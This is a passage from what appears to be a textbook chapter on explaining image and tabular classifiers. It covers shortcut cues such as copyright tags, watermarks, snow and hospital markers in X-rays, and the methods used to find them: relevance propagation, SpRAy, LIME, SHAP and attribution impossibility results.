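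Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules to compute the heat maps for the two horse classifiers. For the neural network, they gave positive contributions double weight and subtracted the negative ones. For the Fisher vector classifier, they used the basic rule and the ε-rule, then spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. Some of the difference between the two heat maps could therefore come from the rules rather than the classifiers.

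Bach and colleagues checked the Fisher vector maps by disturbing regions of each picture with noise, starting with the region of highest relevance. The classifier's score fell faster than when they disturbed regions in random order. This test is easy to pass, because many steps in a random order disturb only empty background.

### Cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car

Editing the photographs gave stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labelled it "horse", while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into the corner of a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse", which it had not done before the edit.

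These edits changed only the tag, so they test reliance more strictly than Pomerleau's comparison of two highway pictures. But the edited photographs are individual examples, and the meadow in the car picture may have made it easier for the tag to change the classification to "horse". Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared horse pictures with and without the tag across the test set. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged pictures than of the untagged ones, while the neural network was largely unaffected. This comparison covers more pictures, but it is not an intervention, and photographs from the same website may be alike in ways other than the tag.

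The researchers suggest two reasons why the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag and the neural network did not. The Fisher vector classifier has separate weights for each quarter of the picture, so a mark that always appears in the same corner is an easy cue to learn. It also learned only from the small PASCAL collection, whereas the neural network had already learned from the much larger ImageNet, which has categories for zebras and sorrel horses. The case is therefore weak evidence that neural networks in general are safer, because one trained only on the same small collection might learn the same cue.

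The Fisher vector classifier also used the surroundings for other categories. Its maps for boats highlighted the water, and boats that hid part of the water received negative scores. When the researchers tested it on a shipwreck on land, it classified the shipwreck as "aeroplane".

Bach and colleagues drew a more doubtful conclusion from pictures of sheep. The Fisher vector maps highlighted the wool, while the neural network's maps highlighted the outline, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned the sheep's exact shape. But Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps can trace outlines even when a network's weights are random. Nobody removed or altered the sheep's outline to check, so this claim, unlike the one about the tag, rests on the maps alone.

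### Sorting thousands of heat maps

People could notice the tag only if they happened to look at the right heat map. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which groups the heat maps for one category so that a person only has to look at a few from each group.

The software first shrinks every heat map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells. It then links each map to those most similar to it, about log(n) of them in a set of n maps. In the simplest version, W_ij is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 if they aren't. D is a table with each map's number of links on its diagonal, and the software computes the eigenvalues of the difference:

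L = D − W

Eigenvalues are numbers that summarise such a table, and one eigenvalue is 0 for each group that has no links to the others. For four heat maps that form two separate pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. Real groups are rarely so separate. If a weak link of 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. The large gap still comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two groups.

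The Fisher vector classifier's horse heat maps produced clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The four groups of maps highlighted a horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and the wooden hurdles of a riding competition. The researchers ran the same analysis on the photographs themselves and on the neural network's heat maps, and neither separated this way. This control makes it unlikely that the groups merely reflected similar-looking photographs.

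The analysis also uncovered a spurious cue that the neural network used. The network's heat maps for aeroplanes formed distinct groups, one of which highlighted the borders of the picture. The network needed square inputs, so the software had filled the empty space beside each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue bands. Changing how the software filled the space strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this cue when they inspected heat maps for all 20 categories by eye.

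SpRAy is best at finding cues that stay in one place, because it compares heat maps cell by cell. If a tag appeared at a different spot in every picture, its heat maps might not form a group. The method doesn't distinguish good cues from spurious ones, so a person has to judge whether a cue, such as a hurdle, is part of the horse.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also used relevance propagation on networks that had learned video games by practice. One network played Atari pinball better than people do. Its heat maps highlighted the scoring switches but not the flippers, the paddles a player uses to hit the ball. When the researchers watched it play, they confirmed what the heat maps had suggested, that the network never used the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball passed over a switch repeatedly, gently enough to avoid the penalty for tilting.

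### Inputs that help without being informative

A network can also rely on an input that tells it nothing about the answer. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Suppose that a network has to work out y from two inputs, where s is interference unrelated to y:

x₁ = y + s, x₂ = s

The best rule is x₁ − x₂, which removes the interference and leaves exactly y:

| y | s | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
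|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

x₂ alone doesn't help predict y, because it is 0 or 5 equally often for both values of y. But changing x₂ from 5 to 0 in the last row raises the network's output from 1 to 6, so the network relies on x₂, and a faithful attribution has to include it. With a baseline of zero, the scores in that row are 6 for x₁ and −5 for x₂.

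A translucent watermark could work the same way. Where it covers a dog, the pixels combine fur and watermark, as x₁ combines y and s. Where it covers a plain wall, the pixels show mostly the watermark, as x₂ does. A network could estimate the watermark from the wall and subtract it from the dog. This would be a good use of the picture rather than a shortcut, and training the network to ignore the watermark might make it less accurate.

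Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, argue that an attribution method meant to find shortcuts should give importance only to inputs that are statistically related to the answer. Marking x₂ is a mistake by that standard, even though the network does rely on it. They add that the usual deletion tests of faithfulness reward methods for marking suppressors such as x₂, since deleting x₂ ruins the output. A method can therefore do well on those tests and still direct someone looking for shortcuts to the wrong part of the picture.

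### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues doubted that the horse case proved as much about heat maps as people had assumed. A heat map might mark a tag simply because the tag is conspicuous. Lapuschkin's team had no version of the classifier trained without tags to compare against. Clark's team made that comparison with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, adding a light, translucent logo with some text near the top of the picture.

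They prepared three versions of the collection. In one, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful cue. In another it was on half of each, and in the last it was on none. For each version they trained 25 small convolutional networks, which differed in their random starting weights and in the split between training and test pictures. They tested every network on all three versions. Each score below is the percentage chance that a network ranks a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat, so guessing would score 50.

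| Watermarks in training | Tested on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested on half of each | Tested on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row had clearly learned to use the watermark as a sign of a dog. They scored highest when it was a good guide to the animal and 13 points lower when it was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks in the middle row scored almost the same on every test.

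The researchers then drew heat maps for each test picture with and without the watermark, using five methods. Three were integrated gradients, a close relative called Gradient SHAP, and deconvolution. The other two were versions of relevance propagation, the ε-rule and the rule that Lapuschkin's team had used for their neural network. To measure how strongly a map marked the watermark, Clark's team ignored the signs of the scores and compared averages:

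relative importance = average score per watermark pixel / average score per pixel of the whole picture

The watermark covered 12% of the picture. A relative importance of 1.8 therefore means that it received about 22% of the total score. The averages for watermarked pictures of dogs were:

| Method | Trained with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Trained with half of each | Trained with none |
|---|---|---|---|
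| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| Relevance propagation, ε-rule | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| Relevance propagation, separate signs | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

Without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.97 and 1.24. So every method highlighted the watermark however the network had been trained, and most strongly for networks whose training images had no watermarks. Even an edge detector gave the watermark a score of 1.58.

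Depending on the method, 45% to 67% of the variation in relative importance came from whether a picture had a watermark. Only 2% to 3% came from whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training or equally common on cats and dogs. Clark and colleagues conclude that these heat maps depend mainly on how conspicuous something is in the test picture, and much less on what the network learned.

Two further experiments suggest that brightness is part of the reason. In one, the researchers repeated the study with the numbers reversed, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, and integrated gradients did so for two of the three kinds of training. The other two methods still gave it more. The lower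 scores are consistent with multiplying by the input, because the light watermark now had values close to 0. Reversing the numbers also meant that methods with a baseline of zero now compared the picture with white instead of black.

In the other experiment, the researchers changed the lightness of 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles. The scores of networks that had learned to associate dark pictures with animals fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when lightness no longer indicated the category. But for four of the five methods, the importance given to lightness varied with the lightness of the test picture, regardless of how the network had been trained.

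### Influence on the output and learning from the data

The comparison with networks trained without watermarks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the watermark affected their output too. Those networks scored 89.8 on clean pictures, 87.1 when half the pictures had a watermark, and 84.7 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The lowest score would make sense if the watermark tended to make a picture look more like a cat to the networks, perhaps because its curves resembled a feature they had learned from real cats.

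A heat map that marks the watermark for such a network may correctly show that the watermark influenced the output. It would be wrong only as evidence that the network had learned from watermarks in training, because a heat map is calculated without the training pictures. The training data would contain no watermarks, but the watermark might still be the reason the network misjudged this particular dog.

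The other comparison is harder to rebut. The networks trained with watermarks on 80% of dogs depended on them heavily, as their 13-point loss of accuracy shows. Accuracy barely changed for the networks trained with watermarks on half of each class. Yet integrated gradients gave the watermark 1.80 in the first group and 1.64 in the second, a difference too small to see in a single map. The networks trained without watermarks had higher values than those that had learned the shortcut. If the maps measured influence well, the networks that had learned the shortcut should have had the higher values.

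Even here, steady accuracy doesn't prove that a network's output is independent of the watermark, since the network may be using it as a suppressor. Ignoring the signs of the scores could also have hidden a real difference between the networks. In a network that had learned the shortcut, the watermark's scores should consistently favour "dog", while in the others they might be a mixture of positive and negative. Adebayo and colleagues had found that integrated gradients maps changed mainly in sign when they shuffled the training labels. A more direct test would subtract each network's output for the clean picture from its output for the watermarked one, then check whether the maps highlight the watermark most strongly in the pictures with the largest differences.

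The horse case doesn't fit the conclusion perfectly either. Both classifiers were given the same photograph, with the tag equally visible, but only one classifier's map highlighted it. In the pinball game, the flippers were clearly visible but received almost no relevance. However, Lapuschkin's team used different rules for the two horse classifiers, and the tag was much smaller than Clark's watermark. Clark and colleagues tested only one basic network design, with each method's default settings, and they acknowledge that other designs may behave differently.

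Their experiment does weaken the heat map as evidence, because a classifier that made no use of the tag could have produced a similar map. The map gave Lapuschkin's team a good reason to look in the corner, but cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car showed that the classifier did use the tag.

### Networks trained without labels

Many networks now learn from unlabeled photographs, and developers can use their output as the input to small classifiers for particular jobs. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports, using heat maps from methods based on relevance propagation, that spurious cues are widespread in these networks too. The problem could spread further than it did with the horses. If a network represented tags more clearly than animals, every classifier built on it would start with the same weakness, and the classifier's developer might never see the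 original training pictures.

An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), examined models that learn what normal examples look like and flag anything unusual, such as a damaged part in a factory. The researchers compared the models' heat maps with pixel-by-pixel annotations of the actual fault. Every model sometimes flagged a faulty picture correctly but because of an area other than the fault, and each did so in a different way.

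Both findings depend on heat maps, so the watermark experiment gives some reason for caution about how common the problem is. A map might highlight a conspicuous bright scratch beside the fault even if the model had responded to the fault itself. However, the anomaly study has some evidence that doesn't depend on the maps. Combining several models that relied on different spurious cues improved anomaly detection, as one would expect if the models had been making different mistakes.

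## The wolf classifier that relied on snow

The researchers who discovered the copyright tag were experts examining their own heat maps. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested whether explanations would help people notice faults in a classifier they had not built. They deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the pictures, then showed its answers to students, first without explanations and then with them.

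### Asking students before and after

The researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They trained a classifier on these photographs, using as its inputs the activations of an early layer of Inception, a network that Google had already trained. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

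The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a wolf without snow labelled "husky" and a husky in snow labelled "wolf". The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then showed the students the same photographs with the patches that had counted most towards each answer, and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible cue.

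| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the explanations may not have caused all of it. No comparison group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and hearing the same questions again may have made students doubt their first answers. The students also knew about spurious cues from their courses. And since the researchers showed them only a bad classifier, we can't tell from the study whether explanations would have lowered their trust in a good one too. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small.

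Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger and stricter test with a similar classifier. Participants studied some of its answers alongside one kind of explanation, then predicted its answers to new photographs without any explanations. After screening, there were 30 people for each kind. A control group instead saw maps of visually conspicuous regions, which did not depend on the classifier. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), half of the answers to be predicted were wrong, so someone who just named the animal in each photograph would have scored 50%.

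Colin and colleagues also used a set of ImageNet photographs, on which participants had to predict the mistakes of a much better classifier. These are the percentages of correct predictions in the last of three sessions:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 58.8 |
| Conspicuous regions (control) | 61.4 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 58.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 58.3 |
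| Grey square | 78.1 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 54.1 |

The result for the control maps makes it unlikely that people did better merely because they had something extra to look at. Explanations helped them find a planted cue that covered a visible part of the picture, but the same methods helped little or not at all on ImageNet, where the classifier's mistakes had no single obvious cause. Colin and colleagues did not report results for the method that Ribeiro's students saw, so their experiment supports this general kind of explanation more than that particular method.

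Ribeiro and colleagues also examined a cue they had not planted. A classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-back posts, but explanations of its predictions highlighted words from the posts' headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was right on only 57.3% of newly collected web pages about the two subjects. Training it without many of these words lowered its accuracy on the held-back posts to 88.6% but raised its accuracy on the web pages to 69.0%.

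### Switching patches off

The students' explanations came from LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Like the moving grey square, it doesn't need the model's weights. For a photograph, it works as follows:

1. Split the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the probability of the label.
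4. Give each copy a closeness score, which is higher the more it resembles the original.
5. Find the linear model that best predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches are on, counting errors on close copies more heavily.
6. Display the patches with the largest positive coefficients.

The linear model g has one coefficient per patch:

g(z) = c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here z_i is 1 if patch i is on and 0 if it is grey. LIME chooses the constant c and the coefficients to minimise:

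Σ_z π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

f(z) is the network's probability for the altered copy, and π(z) is the copy's closeness to the original photograph x. D measures the distance between them, and σ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. Ω(g) keeps the explanation short by ruling out any model that uses more than a chosen number of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues used ten for photographs, and explaining one of Inception's answers took about ten minutes.

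Suppose that a photograph of a husky in snow has only two patches, and that each patch switched off halves the closeness. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Snow | Husky | Network's probability of "wolf" | Closeness | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.90 | 1 | 0.88 |
| on | grey | 0.86 | 1/2 | 0.90 |
| grey | on | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.14 |
| grey | grey | 0.24 | 1/4 | 0.16 |

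The best linear model is 0.16 + 0.74 × snow − 0.02 × husky. LIME would highlight the snow because its coefficient is much larger. The squared errors, each multiplied by its copy's closeness to the original, add up to 0.0036, and any other constant and coefficients give a higher total. The linear model is least accurate for the all-grey copy, where it is off by 0.08, because errors there count least.

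### How the settings change the answer

LIME can only find cues that its patches can represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels any sepia-toned photograph "retro". Greying out patches one by one would not reveal that the model relies on the tint of the whole picture. The colour of the greyed-out patches can also affect the result. The wolf classifier responded to light backgrounds as well as snow, so it might have treated a light grey patch as more snow.

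The closeness scores can matter even more. Suppose the software divides the snow into two patches, either of which is enough for "wolf", as in the network y = min(1, x₁ + x₂). Using all four combinations of on and off, and multiplying the closeness by a for each patch switched off, LIME gives both patches the same coefficient:

w₁ = w₂ = a / (1 + a)

If a is 1, so that all copies count equally, each patch gets ½. If a is ½, each gets ⅓, and if a is 1/10, each gets about 0.09. The network and the photograph are the same in every case. With a small a, LIME mostly compares the original with copies that lack only one patch, and these comparisons show no effect.

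Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME's faithfulness on text classifiers that used at most ten words for any document, so they knew which words LIME should find. On average, it found more than 90% of them. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful to simple text classifiers, but a deep network's response to a photograph may be far from linear even for copies that differ only slightly from the original. LIME can at least measure how badly its linear model fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users that figure.

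### Shapley values and SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's settings were heuristic choices, and looked for scores that would satisfy three fixed requirements. The scores must add up to the difference between the network's output and its output with no inputs known. An input that is missing must score 0. And if a network changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score must not fall. They showed that only one set of scores qualifies, the Shapley values from game theory:

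φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in group S are on, and the sum covers every group that leaves out input i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

For y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs at 1, there are two groups without x₁. The empty group has a fraction of 0! × 1!/2! = ½, and adding x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1. The group containing only x₂ has a fraction of 1! × 0!/2! = ½, but adding x₁ leaves the output at 1:

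φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The same calculation gives φ₂ = ½. With ten interchangeable inputs instead of two, each would score 1/10, so a low score may mean only that the network has many substitutes for an input.

In the husky photograph, the Shapley values are 0.71 for the snow and −0.05 for the husky. They add up to 0.66, exactly the difference between the classifier's outputs for the whole photograph (0.90) and the all-grey one (0.24). LIME's linear model predicted 0.88 for the whole photograph instead of 0.90.

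Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's procedure gives Shapley values if Ω is 0 and the closeness of a copy with k of its M patches on is:

π = (M − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose k patches from M) × k × (M − k) ]

With four patches, copies that keep one, two or three of them get weights of ¼, ⅛ and ¼. A nearly empty picture therefore counts as much as a nearly complete one, whereas LIME gives the nearly empty one little influence. Copies that keep none or all of the patches get infinite weight, which forces the linear model to match the classifier's output on them exactly. Computing the values exactly takes one query for every combination of patches, which is over a million for 20 patches, so in practice the software tests only a sample.

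### Combinations that could never occur

SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's name for their scores, also has to define a missing input. In principle, v(S) is the network's average output over all examples that share the known values. In practice, it is much easier to assume that the inputs are independent and fill the gaps with values from any other examples. If a bank's model uses age and years of employment, the software may then run the model on a 20-year-old who has worked for 35 years. The bank never trained the model on such a person, so its output could be anything.

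Suppose that two inputs are always equal in real data, and that (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. The two models below give the same answers on both, and differ only on the combination (1, 0), which never occurs. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂ for the example (1, 1):

| Model | Output for (1, 0) | Scores, filling gaps independently | Scores, using real combinations only |
|---|---|---|---|
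| x₁ | 1 | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| x₁ + 10·x₁·(1 − x₂) | 11 | 3 and −2½ | ¼ and ¼ |

With independent filling, the second model's scores mostly reflect its output on an impossible input. Averaging only over real combinations avoids this, but then x₂ scores ¼ even in the model that ignores it. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes both versions as natural and common, so anyone reading a SHAP score needs to know which one produced it. A developer can also build a model to make explanations like these misleading.

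Correlated inputs are hard to rank by importance even when nobody tests the model on impossible combinations of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, one training run may produce a model that uses only x₁, and another may produce an equally accurate model that uses only x₂. A faithful ranking has to differ between the two models, so it isn't stable.

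### From a high score to reliance

The networks min(1, x₁ + x₂) and (x₁ + x₂)/2 both output 1 when both inputs are 1. Lowering x₁ slightly from there changes only the output of (x₁ + x₂)/2. But Shapley values and integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, give each input ½ in both networks, so nobody could tell the networks apart from these scores alone.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this problem applies to SHAP, integrated gradients and any other method that meets two conditions. First, the scores must add up to the change in output from the baseline. Second, if a network adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score must depend only on its own function.

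The theorem also assumes that the inputs vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. The possible networks must be varied enough to combine any behaviour near the example with simple bends elsewhere, which ordinary ReLU networks can do. Finally, the theorem assumes that the user sees the scores but knows nothing else that would narrow down the possible networks.

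A network with one input is enough to follow the reasoning. With a baseline of 0, the score of x at x = 1 must equal f(1) − f(0), because there is no other input to share the credit:

| f(x) | Score at x = 1 | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| min(1, 2x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| min(4x, 3 − 2x) | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| the size of 2x − 1, ignoring its sign | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |

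The score can be 1 whether the output rises, stays flat or falls near x = 1, and it can be 0 even when the output rises steeply there. The scores depend on how the output changes between the baseline and the example, but the user wants to know how it changes near the example.

Now suppose that someone uses a rule to decide from the score alone whether a network is sensitive to small changes in an input. If the rule answers "yes" with a probability of 70% for a given score, it is right 70% of the time for a sensitive network with that score and 30% of the time for an insensitive one. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for the networks on which a rule does worst:

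chance of being right if the network is sensitive + chance of being right if it is not ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also reaches 1. The same limit applies to determining whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, which matters to someone who wants to improve a credit application. The plain gradient answers such questions if the changes are small enough, because it depends only on the network's behaviour at the example.

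This kind of mistake has practical consequences. Liu and colleagues, who studied the entry criteria for cancer trials, concluded that criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measure of survival. But a Shapley value can also be zero because opposite effects cancel. If a model outputs 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on, and both are on, each input raises the output by 1 when it is switched on first and lowers it by 1 when it is switched on second. Its Shapley value is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, even though switching off either input changes the output from 0 to 1.

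The theorem is about the worst case, and training may rarely produce such networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small pictures. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect on the output with the methods' scores. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the pictures.

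The results for pictures are weaker evidence against heat maps than they may seem, because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate input and tested ten at a time, whereas the explanations of the wolf classifier were about whole patches. Greying out the snow is also a much larger change than 10% of a pixel's range. The theorem implies that concluding "the network relies on this" from a high score requires some further fact about the network or the data. It doesn't imply that a high score is usually wrong.

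### Starting from a class of models or a question

Günther and colleagues make that further fact part of the definition of an explanation. They call an explanation of an answer informative if the models that fit both the explanation and the answer form a less complex class than all the models that could have produced the answer. They measure complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the models in a class can match random labels.

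By this standard, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. Suppose a model outputs 5 at x = 1 and has a gradient of 2 there. A smooth function can turn sharply just after x = 1, so the output at x = 1.1 could be almost anything. But if the developer guarantees that the gradient changes by no more than 1 for each unit of x, the output at x = 1.1 must lie between 5.195 and 5.205. SHAP is also uninformative about decision trees in general, but it is informative if the trees have only a few levels.

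Günther and colleagues therefore propose that developers disclose such limits on their models, or guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region around the example. They doubt that current explanations of single decisions would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Their proofs concern data in tables, and developers of large image networks may also find it hard to prove a limit tight enough to be useful.

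Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, blame the usual axioms, which they consider too restrictive. They instead choose scores for the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and build other models by adding these together. One version of their method scores x₁ by the average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ takes every value from 0 to 1. At (1, 1), both inputs score 1 in min(1, x₁ + x₂) but ¾ in (x₁ + x₂)/2, so the two functions now get different scores. But both inputs would also score 1 in a network that ignores them and always outputs 1. The method makes the choice of initial scores explicit, but a bad choice can still produce misleading results.

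*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of inputs, arguing that individual scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), a single score of 1 for the pair would match the drop in output when both inputs are removed. Someone still has to choose the groups.

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that researchers should decide what question they want to answer before they choose an explanation method. They compare an explanation to a statistic such as an average, which reduces something complicated to a few numbers and is useful only if people know what question those numbers answer. They consider "Which inputs are important?" too vague because different attribution methods give very different answers to it. "What would have to change for the model to give a different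 answer?" is clearer, and a researcher can answer it for a particular example by finding the smallest such change.

With a question that precise, the most reliable method may be to query the network directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the chance that n random queries will reveal whether changing an input by up to δ can move the output by at least ε:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

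L is the steepest rate at which the output can change. If L is 1, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, five queries detect the effect of a single input 92% of the time. For ten pixels that can all change together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar success rate takes roughly 20,000 queries, and this number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Snow covers thousands of pixels, so nobody could test every change to it. A researcher would have to choose a few realistic ones, such as replacing the snow behind a husky with grass.

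## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital, and the patient's race

When a medical network is used at a new hospital, much of the background changes without anyone editing the images, because the scanners, patients and working habits are different. External validation means testing a network on data from a place that supplied none of its training examples. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested a pneumonia detector this way and found that its excellent score at the hospitals that supplied its training data depended a good deal on recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray.

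### A pneumonia detector in three hospital systems

The chest X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in one collection than in the other two:

| Source | X-rays | Labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| NIH | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana | 3,807 | 1.0% |

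The detector was a convolutional network with about 7 million weights. Zech and colleagues scored it by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that it ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They trained one version on each of the two large collections and one on both together:

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
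|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The version trained on both scored 0.931 inside its home hospitals and 0.815 outside them. But 0.931 is also well above what the same detector scored at either home hospital alone, which looks odd until one considers which X-rays the pooled test compares. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia X-rays in the two collections and only 20.1% of the others. Someone who ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at a single lung, would score:

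AUC = ½ + ½ × (0.915 − 0.201) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues tried this rule on the test X-rays and got 0.861. The detector ranked patients about as well in Indiana (0.815) as within Mount Sinai (0.805), so the outside test mainly showed that the inside score was inflated. The Indiana figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

Differences in labelling may also explain part of the drop in score between NIH and Mount Sinai. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than was used for the other two collections.

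### How the network could tell the hospitals apart

Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 X-rays from NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But cropping out the token would not have hidden the hospital. The network's last convolutional layer divided each X-ray into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspect that the network detected subtle differences in how the hospitals took, processed and compressed their images.

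A network also told X-rays from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards apart from those of its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The researchers learned only by looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's files had inverted brightness, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so a pneumonia detector built for this hospital alone could have used the scanner as a cue.

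A network that can name the hospital proves that the X-rays contain the information. It doesn't prove that the pneumonia detector used it. For that, Zech and colleagues changed the training data. They assembled five collections, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. Only its division between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
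|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the detector scored on images from the hospitals it was trained on. When the hospital did not predict the diagnosis, the detector scored almost the same on those images as on images from outside. This is strong evidence that the detectors learned to use the hospital an image came from. The evidence that this made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because with only 39 cases the confidence intervals for the scores of 0.641 and 0.732 overlap.

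### COVID-19 detectors trained on two sources

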